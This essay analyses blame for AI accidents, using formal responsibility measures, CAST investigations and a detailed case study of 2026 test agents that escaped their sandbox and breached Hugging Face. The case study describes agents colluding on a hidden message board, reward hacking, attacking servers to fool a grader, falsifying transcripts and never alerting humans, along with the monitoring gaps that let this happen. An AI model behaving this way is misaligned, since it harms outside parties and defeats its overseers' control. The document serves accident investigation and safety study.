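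*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) also gives a formal argument for the Shapley value. It lists three requirements for dividing a group's blame: all of it must go to someone, people who contribute equally must get equal shares, and someone who contributes more in one scenario than in another must not get a smaller share in the first. Only the Shapley value meets all three. The argument is strong if the total is fixed, as with a bill for damages, but weaker for moral responsibility, because a second culprit doesn't make the first less guilty.

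Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley value to safeguards that work only some of the time. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The chance of a crash was therefore 12% even if both braked, 60% if only the second did, and 20% if only the first did. The first car's share is the average of what its failure to brake added in the two possible orders:

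½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64

The second car's share is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, because braking could not have removed that risk. The first car's share is larger because it had a better chance of stopping.

This makes sense for drivers who can't choose their brakes, but it can reward companies for buying weak filters. An operator that buys a weak filter and then switches it off gets a smaller share than one that switches off a good filter. To avoid this, an investigator would have to count the purchase as a separate decision.

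None of these numbers measures moral blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done. Someone who turned the filter off to save a little money would get the same score as someone who turned it off because it was blocking messages to an ambulance service.

Chockler and Halpern do take account of what people knew in a second measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given her beliefs before she acted. Suppose the engineer who set the permissions thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had the habit and, separately, a 90% chance that the filter was on. If the agent had the habit, her degree of responsibility would be 1 with the filter on and 1/2 with it off. Without the habit it would be 0. Her degree of blame is therefore:

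0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½) = 0.095

Now suppose she had an unread test report that put the chance of the habit at 50%. The same calculation, using the beliefs she should have had, gives 0.475, five times as much. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use different sets of beliefs, and their formula can't determine which is right. Most disagreement about how much to blame the engineer would probably be about whether she should have read the report.

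### Accidents in which nothing breaks

All of these methods start from a list of candidate causes, and investigators tend to fill it with things that visibly went wrong. Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which American patients got extra care. It used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because of existing inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure was hiding it. An investigator looking for a fault in the software might have found none.

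Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative for such cases. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argues that the best explanations of accidents go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones. On this view, people, rules and software are supposed to keep a process within safe limits, and an accident means that these controls were inadequate. Her method for analysing accidents this way is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that investigators have applied CAST to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, and recommends it for serious incidents with advanced AI.

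MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* illustrates the method with the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. Paul Nelson, a pilot at the airline, did the analysis. It begins by naming the hazard (aircraft using the wrong runway) and the limit the controls should have enforced (no aircraft uses the wrong runway).

The next step is to describe the physical events. The aircraft took off from a runway that was too short for it, and nothing on board had failed. The investigator then looks at whoever directly controlled the process, in this case the pilots, and asks what they were supposed to do, what they did that was unsafe, what they believed and what conditions they were working in. After that the investigator moves outwards to the people and organisations that should have helped the pilots avoid the mistake, and asks the same questions about each:

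| Party | Unsafe action or omission | Belief | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Went to runway 26 instead of 22; did not check the runway against the compass | They were on runway 22, and its lights were out | Darkness, tiredness, an inaccurate airport chart |
| Airline | Left a local notice out of the pilots' papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would include such notices | Bankruptcy |
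| Air traffic controller | Left some local notices out of the broadcast; cleared the take-off without checking where the aircraft was | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | Tiredness, doing two jobs alone |
| Control tower's management | Gave one controller both jobs | A spoken instruction to use two was only a preference | Too little money for overtime |
| Airport | Put up only minimal signs after changing a taxiway | Following federal guidelines made the airport safe enough | Full compliance in its last three inspections |

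An investigator who looked only at the pilots would have found several real mistakes and could have recommended more training. The wider analysis shows that the airline was relying on a broadcast, and that the controller had left some of the notices out of it. The airline and the controller may each have looked only slightly careless, but together they left the pilots without a warning. Investigators doing this wider analysis also look for feedback that should have reached someone and didn't. For example, the airport had no way of learning that pilots found the new route confusing.

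In the dental case, the limit would be that no program may delete the only copy of a patient's record. The supplier's delete command worked properly, and the agent had permission to use it. The engineer on duty had to approve or stop deletions but couldn't see whether a backup existed. The operations manager knew there was no backup, but nothing connected the backup settings to the agent's permissions. One remedy would be software that removes the agent's permission to delete whenever backups are paused. Someone who only wanted to know whom to blame might never think of this remedy.

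The method has drawbacks. Nelson's analysis covers about ten parties, almost all of which did something unsafe, but it doesn't rank them, so an airport with enough money for only two improvements would have to choose on other grounds. Investigators who use CAST also assume from the start that people were trying to do their jobs well, which encourages witnesses to talk but could lead an investigator to excuse recklessness. The MIT course leaves blame to the courts, which may then have to repeat much of the investigators' work.

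### Mapping who was supposed to do what

Omissions are particularly hard to handle in a causal explanation. The dental clinic would still have its records if the clerk, the investor, or anyone else with access to a disk had copied them. By the but-for test, each person's failure to do so is a cause, but most of these failures are irrelevant because most of these people had no duty to make a copy.

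Ryan and colleagues developed a way to diagram these duties. Each diagram links every actor, including the AI system, to the decisions, actions and omissions for which it is responsible. An asterisk marks anything the AI system does itself. The diagram also includes resources, such as the information someone needs for a task. An analyst then checks the links against a list of possible problems. In the earlier methods that Ryan and colleagues build on, the analyst asks, for instance, whether a task is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated, and whether someone might do it too late or never.

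A diagram of the dental company would show that the engineer had to watch the agent and answer calls at the same time, and that nobody had the job of telling him what he needed to know about the backups. It would also show that nobody was assigned to check for a recent backup before giving deletion rights to a program. A chain of causes would probably omit this unassigned task because it lists only events.

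Assigned duties can also be unclear. Kroll and colleagues describe a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey an automated warning system or whether they or a controller may overrule it. Similar conflicts are likely wherever an AI system advises a professional who makes the final decision.

Ryan and colleagues have applied their method to the Tempe crash and to a system that predicts complications of diabetes. They accept that nobody could record every decision that affects safety. People who fear blame after an accident also have a reason to describe their duties narrowly, so a diagram is more reliable if the company drew it beforehand and people actually worked as it shows.

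### Gaps in the evidence

Every one of these methods needs facts that may no longer be available. An investigator of the leak would need to know whether the agent emailed or uploaded the records, which may be impossible to find out without a log of its actions. Aircraft and ships carry recorders to preserve this kind of evidence. Software developers automatically keep a history of changes to their code, but Kroll and colleagues point out that developers record changes in what the software is meant to do only in informal notes, if at all. An investigator may therefore learn exactly when someone switched off the filter but not why. More paperwork may not help, because a large pile of irrelevant or mistaken documents can be worse than none.

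*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record for systems in which several AI agents act on behalf of different people. Investigators could use the same record for a blame-free analysis like CAST and for working out how much each party contributed to an accident, which courts and insurers need to know. The record would be more useful for establishing what the agents did than for finding out what a manager was thinking when she gave an agent its permissions.

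Investigators also often can't make a model repeat what it did. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can behave differently when given the same task twice. If leaks are rare, an investigator may repeat the task dozens of times without seeing one. Testing whether a particular instruction contributed is much harder. If removing it would halve the rate of leaks from 2% of attempts to 1%, the investigator needs about 2,300 attempts with the instruction and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result only measures how often the model leaks records and can't prove what would have happened on the evening of the leak without the instruction. The test also requires the same files and tools and the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced.

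Hindsight distorts how investigators read the evidence that survives. Once they know that the folder labelled "old" held the only copy of six years of records, the engineer's failure to open it looks foolish. At the time, it was one of many folders, and most of the others were probably leftovers. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. A list of what people should have done doesn't explain why they did something else.

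Investigators also have to decide where to stop. In the dental case they could stop at the deletion, the permissions, the agent's training or the investor's deadline. CAST partly limits the search by adding another party only if it helps to explain an inadequate control already on the list, but the Comair analysis still reached the Federal Aviation Administration. Leveson (2004) warns that an investigator's idea of how accidents happen affects which data they collect and which causes they find. The causes found by formal methods also depend on how the investigator frames the question. In Halpern's forest fire, lightning and the match are each only part of a cause if the investigator asks just whether the forest burned, but each is a full cause if the investigator also distinguishes a fire with two sources from a fire with one. A sensible place to stop is the last party that could realistically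 prevent a similar accident, but people will disagree about who that is.

The choice matters more when the investigators work for one of the parties. An AI developer usually controls the logs, the model and access to the staff, so outsiders depend on what it publishes. OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, for example, didn't name the people who approved the release. A company can protect itself without lying by stopping the investigation at a technical cause or at a supplier. Kroll and colleagues argue that internal critics who lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence may give only the appearance of scrutiny. Most AI accidents have no equivalent of the NTSB, which had none of these problems when it investigated Uber. It found fault with the company's management as well as the driver.

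### What incident databases record

Databases of many incidents might reveal patterns that a single investigation can't. The AI Incident Database, the largest source for the figures in the first section, lists each system's alleged developer and deployer, and who was allegedly harmed. Its entries, based mainly on news stories and other public reports, are useful for finding cases and seeing which companies were involved. They contain much less about who chose the training rewards or paused the backups, because journalists rarely know.

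MIT's tracker sorts these reports by cause, but its broad headings give far less detail than Nelson's analysis of the Comair crash. It has no category for rushed releases, so a researcher can't use it to count the accidents that involved one.

Reporting bias makes even simple totals hard to interpret. Suppose there are 100 frauds using AI in a year and 400 accidents inside companies. Victims of fraud often go to the police or the press, so 60 of the frauds become public. Companies keep most accidents private, so only 20 become public. Frauds would then make up 75% of the database but only 20% of all incidents. The bias can also change over time. If journalists become more interested in AI agents, the number of recorded accidents will rise even if agents are becoming safer.

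The dental company's deletion would probably never appear in such a database unless the clinic complained in public. A near miss, in which the engineer stopped the agent in time, would be even less likely to appear, although people could learn nearly the same lessons from it. Aviation and medicine have dealt with this partly through schemes that protect people who report hazards. Kroll and colleagues think AI companies need something similar, because without it an employee who reports a mistake takes a personal risk and may not change anything.

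## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, decision by decision

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused one of the best-documented AI accidents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials, some private data and four private collections of code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset.

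OpenAI's technical report of 26 August covers what both its staff and its agents did. Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also studied the agents and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

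In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the code for any task without breaking in. They believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got the code. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their codes.

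### The decisions in order

OpenAI identifies some of the teams involved but none of the people.

| Decision | Who made it | Why it seemed reasonable | What was known then | Evidence that another choice would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June: reward finished tasks, sometimes even when the agent had gone out of bounds | Designers of the research model | Persistence is useful, and there were too many tasks to check each one | Reward hacking was an old problem, but OpenAI found these cases only afterwards | Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run |
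| Use a test with tasks that no model had solved | The test's authors and OpenAI's evaluators | It is hard to tell whether a task is impossible | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198 |
| Give some agents very large reasoning budgets | OpenAI's evaluators | They wanted to measure the most the models could do | OpenAI had trained the research model to persist | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board |
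| Switch off the safeguards used in products | OpenAI's evaluators | Some of them would have blocked the test | The test measured skill at hacking | OpenAI estimates that production instructions and tooling can cut the behaviour to under 1% of baseline |
| Give agents a shared software service and shared credentials | OpenAI's research staff | Agents needed software, and this avoided direct internet access | The service was not built to keep its users apart | Mixed: agents made a new board after OpenAI removed the shared credentials |
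| Late May: let work continue after seeing the board and forbidden internet access | An internal team saw both; OpenAI doesn't say who decided | OpenAI gives no reason | Agents were communicating and reaching the internet | OpenAI says some early signals should have led to an earlier response |
| 27 June: advise that the run need not stop | On-call staff | OpenAI gives no reason | Agents were using the board to move through the network | Their activity continued and crashed the service on 4 July |
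| 7 July: restart the tests | OpenAI doesn't say | Staff had rebuilt the service and blocked the known route | Agents had gained administrator control of the old service | The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs started after this |
| Run the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning | OpenAI doesn't say | Monitoring had focused on internal coding | OpenAI already monitored other work this way | OpenAI estimates that its later monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
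| 19 July: investigate an alert and stop the runs | Security staff | The alert showed unusual use of credentials | Hugging Face had announced a breach three days before | The attack on Hugging Face had already ended on 13 July |

### What the agents learned in training

The research model's training was meant to make it persistent and good at working with other agents. Some of its tasks were broken by accident. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, although it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way to get them and tried unsuccessfully to break into the service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later an agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and started writing their own.

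Some agents earned reward by doing things they weren't allowed to do. One had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Another had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and scored well. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

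This fits the experiments in which cheating on coding tasks spread to other misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence because nobody has published a comparison with a model trained the same way without the faulty tasks. The model might have become better at probing simply because it became more capable. Even so, rewarding it for copying the program made copying more likely, whatever other causes there were.

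OpenAI's designers repair faulty tasks and rewards when they find them, and they point out that a clever shortcut is often what a user wants. They struggled to tell useful shortcuts from cheating across an enormous number of attempts. The agents often described their cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor reading it could have helped.

### Unsolved tasks and long budgets

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other (93% spread over 198 tasks, against 7% spread over 700). An agent with a solvable task could stop once it solved it, while one with an impossible task could keep looking until its budget ran out, which in some cases took days.

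Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Both figures could be right if models had passed some of the impossible tasks in another way, since OpenAI's grader checked only the code they submitted. In that case, models had also cheated on some of the tasks earlier counted as solved, and the test had been overstating their skill.

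The evaluators could have set lower budgets for the 198 tasks. They would have lost some information, because a test of maximum capability should detect when a model solves one of these tasks for the first time. They could also have told agents to report a task as impossible and given credit for doing so.

The missing check in OpenAI's grader probably made things worse. The agents' instructions said that they would fail if they used any route except the intended flaw, and the benchmark's published paper described a check for this. If the instructions had matched the grader, many agents would probably have submitted their codes on 8 or 9 July and stopped there. The test results would have been worthless, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack anyone. But if OpenAI had built the check, the agents would still have had the same reason to try to fool it.

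### Which safeguards the test had to do without

OpenAI said from the start that it had reduced the safeguards on purpose, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Reducing one of them was plainly necessary, because the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products would have blocked the test.

The argument is weaker for the other missing safeguards. In its products, OpenAI instructs models to stay within bounds and can have a second model review risky commands before they run. Either safeguard might lower a model's score, so an evaluator has some reason to leave it out. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff affects the score only if someone steps in. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*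 (2026) confirms that they did not run on these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI made both estimates of what safeguards would have achieved. In what it calls preliminary experiments, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and tooling of its coding product, Codex. With this setup, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions used for research models. If the same reduction had applied in July, fewer than seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700.

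But the agents did not act independently. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others, so a handful of agents might have been enough for a breach. With so few agents on the board, the attack might also never have escalated. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which makes the baseline hard for others to reproduce.

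The other estimate is that OpenAI's later monitoring system would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. By then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so a monitor built before July might have done worse. OpenAI doesn't say how often the later system raises false alarms, and if they were frequent, staff might not have taken the alert seriously. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and on 27 June staff had received an alert and let the run continue.

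### Warnings from May to July

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, OpenAI agents in unrelated research also wrote to Hugging Face using credentials that people had left in public. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time.

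The alert on 27 June concerned agents searching the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the board to move around, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this decision. The team may have considered hacking normal in a hacking test, which would be a good reason to ignore an agent attacking its assigned target, but these agents were attacking the company's own network. They had gained administrator control of the software service the day before the alert, but OpenAI discovered this only after the crash on 4 July.

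On 5 and 6 July, staff took the service offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the route they knew about and told the supplier about the flaw. A good security team does roughly the same after a break-in, and these repairs may keep out an attacker who is outside the system. But on 7 July, OpenAI itself started the same model on the same test again, inside the repaired system. Early the next day agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they had a new message board.

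According to OpenAI, rebuilding the service had wiped the old board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board or grasp its importance. An earlier account in Fortune (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI's executives, describes the rebuild as an attempt to stop the messages. The two accounts may come from people who knew different things. Staff had seen the board in May and again in June, so knowledge was scattered, as it was before the Challenger launch.

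Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started later. Stopping it would have mattered if staff had then found out how the agents were communicating and delayed the July tests until they could block or monitor that communication. Acting in May might have mattered more, since the research model had access to the board for part of its training and learned to use it. The restart had the clearest effect, because these agents would not have run without it, although a later restart with the same weaknesses might only have postponed the attack.

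The shared credentials are a plausible cause that fails the but-for test, because OpenAI had removed them before July's tests and the agents built a board anyway. The credentials' effect on the attack was probably indirect, through what the model had learned while it still had them.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its public summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further by claiming the breach could have been prevented. A quicker response could still have left some of the weaknesses in place.

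Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. It said an AI agent system had driven the attack but didn't know whose it was (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's systems and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

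### The other parties' shares

JFrog makes Artifactory, the software that the agents used to reach the internet and each other. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) points to release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. JFrog was responsible for those flaws, but a buyer has to expect some undiscovered flaws in any large program. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory and relied on it to separate powerful hacking agents from the internet. Artifactory is a tool for distributing packages, and Wijk and colleagues understand that JFrog did not design it to stop users from communicating.

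The benchmark's developers unintentionally included impossible tasks, because establishing whether a flaw is usable can take long research. They had no control over how many agents OpenAI would run, for how long, or with what access. They could have marked the doubtful tasks more clearly, but OpenAI had its own record of 198 tasks on which every model had failed.

Hugging Face's system for processing datasets had two weaknesses that let the agents run their own commands. The agents went from one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours, which suggests that the internal barriers were weak. Hugging Face detected and ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it, and has since fixed both weaknesses. Hugging Face seems unlikely to test in court whether OpenAI must pay for the damage, according to The Next Web's *The AI that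 hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

Users whose credentials were public made the attack easier. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Suppose that any one of them would have been enough and that the agents would have found no others. The breach would then have happened even if any one of the 14 owners had kept theirs private. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each owner has a degree of responsibility of 1/14, because preventing the breach would also have required the other 13 to keep their credentials private. Hugging Face could have prevented the problem by finding the credentials first.

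The agents also used resources belonging to two other outsiders. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a test application open to anyone, and the agents used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents also stored files in an account at a service that OpenAI doesn't name, using a credential its owner had exposed.

### Misalignment, weak security or poor safety culture

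Much of the evidence supports the view that the models were misaligned. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in the attack. That figure overstates how common the behaviour was, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never reached the board. Still, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

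A few agents refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and ran its potentially destructive cloud commands only as simulations. The agents seem to have been careful about damage while knowingly accessing things without permission, which is better than recklessness but still misaligned.

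Others see the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. Shared credentials, exposed keys and weak internal barriers are familiar problems that a human attacker could also have used. This reading explains the week after 27 June well, because unexplained movement through a company's network is a reason to act whether a person or a program is responsible. It explains less well why the attack began. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test, and some of the flaws they used were previously unknown.

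CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. This seems right about the immediate causes. Well-aligned agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face even with a way in, and proper isolation would have stopped even misaligned agents from reaching it. The conclusion also suits OpenAI to some extent, since both failures sound technical.

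Critics put more weight on the people in charge. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz calls letting the models continue after the July rebuild an "utterly insane move" and doubts that OpenAI understands how badly it went wrong. The record includes repeated warnings that didn't lead to a halt, and a restart two days after staff had found an administrator-level break-in. A poor safety culture could explain this, but staff may also have lacked the authority to stop a run, or treated each event as a technical fault because they had no procedure for agents that cooperate without permission. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Nothing published shows a manager overruling a warning to meet a deadline, as happened before the Challenger launch.

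The problem may not be unique to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. A fault specific to OpenAI's culture is therefore a less complete explanation, although close competitors may share bad habits.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The company limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, the extent of the break-in, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Apart from one transcript, nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

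They could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way with a smaller budget or solvable tasks. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. The first two sets had gaps, and OpenAI supplied much more after they pointed these out. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

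The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI analysts, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts had lied. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were only small, obvious trials. The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable because the messages survive, but claims about the agents' motives depend more on the AI analysts' judgement.

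OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that while editing they were mindful that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and the report contains much that is embarrassing for OpenAI.

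The larger limitation is that Wijk and colleagues, unlike the NTSB after the Tempe crash, had no mandate to ask why staff let the June run continue or who approved the July restart. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check the company's two estimates. For most of the decisions in the table, the only account comes from OpenAI, which made those decisions and published its account before finishing its review of how staff had handled the warnings.

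## Who deserves blame when many people contributed

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach doesn't name the people who let the June run continue or approved the July restart. Even if it did, it would be hard to say how much blame each person deserved. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no single decision was enough to cause the attack. Philosophers distinguish the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine does something that nobody chose or expected, from the problem of many hands, which arises when many people each contribute a little.

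### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame require both control and knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes these as minimum thresholds, meaning that a person must have enough influence over what happens and know enough of the relevant facts. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge.

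Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be blamed for her staff's mistake if she should have known such mistakes were likely, even if she did not foresee that exact one. For example, she may have given the staff strong incentives to finish quickly.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the operating manual largely settles who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. The same applies to simple products that need no written manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

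Machine learning weakens both people's control over a system and their knowledge of it, since nobody writes the rules the model follows. Matthias adds that a person often can't supervise such a machine because it works too fast or has information she lacks.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias concludes that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

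1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its harmful actions.
4. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

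One of his examples is a Mars rover steered by a technician on Earth, whose radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would blame the technician. But if the rover steers itself, having learned from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

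Society could avoid the gap by refusing to use such machines. Matthias thinks most people would not accept this, because simpler machines can't do jobs such as planetary exploration or automated diagnosis.

The second step fits today's language models less well than it fits the rover. Most models stop learning before release, so testers can examine the same weights that customers will use. Researchers can also partly inspect a network's internal activity, which Matthias thought impossible. But agents remain hard to predict because they meet new situations and pick up information as they work, as OpenAI's agents did from their message board.

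The first step is more doubtful, because people often deserve blame for harm they could not have predicted in detail. A drunk driver who hits someone is to blame even though he didn't know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. He is right about that, but blame doesn't depend on a guarantee. If a manufacturer knows that one in a thousand of its robot dogs will injure a child, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which child would be hurt.

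### Blame for using an unpredictable machine

A natural reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to release the machine or switch it on can deserve blame for that choice. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without warning buyers of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter.

In the dental case, we mostly want to know about that separate matter. The operations manager couldn't have predicted which folder the agent would delete, but she knew any deletion would be permanent. OpenAI's staff could hardly have predicted that agents would find Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, but when they restarted the tests, they knew that earlier agents had taken administrator control of an internal service.

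This reply doesn't cover every case, because using an unpredictable machine is sometimes reasonable. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer is harmed. But if the designers explained this limitation and the patient had no better way to get a diagnosis, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

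Blame for taking a risk may also seem too small for the harm that follows. Suppose two companies release equally risky agents with equal care, and only one of the agents kills someone. Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky company deserves more blame. They debated similar cases, such as two equally careless drivers, long before AI.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises an argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that society should accept some harm for which no one is to blame. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we tolerate this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate AI failures similarly, if developers make them as rare as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each person as low as they can.

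Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is over whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. The objection is strongest for new kinds of failure, since operators already have a fairly good idea of what care requires for familiar ones, such as an agent misusing a password it finds in a file.

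### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It doesn't mistake them for a threat. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial instead:

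1. Fighting a war justly requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they told the buyers about the weapon's limitations, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict or control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because she doesn't control its choice.
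4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody could punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer, and whose suffering other people can take seriously.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to the enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents without a culprit happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

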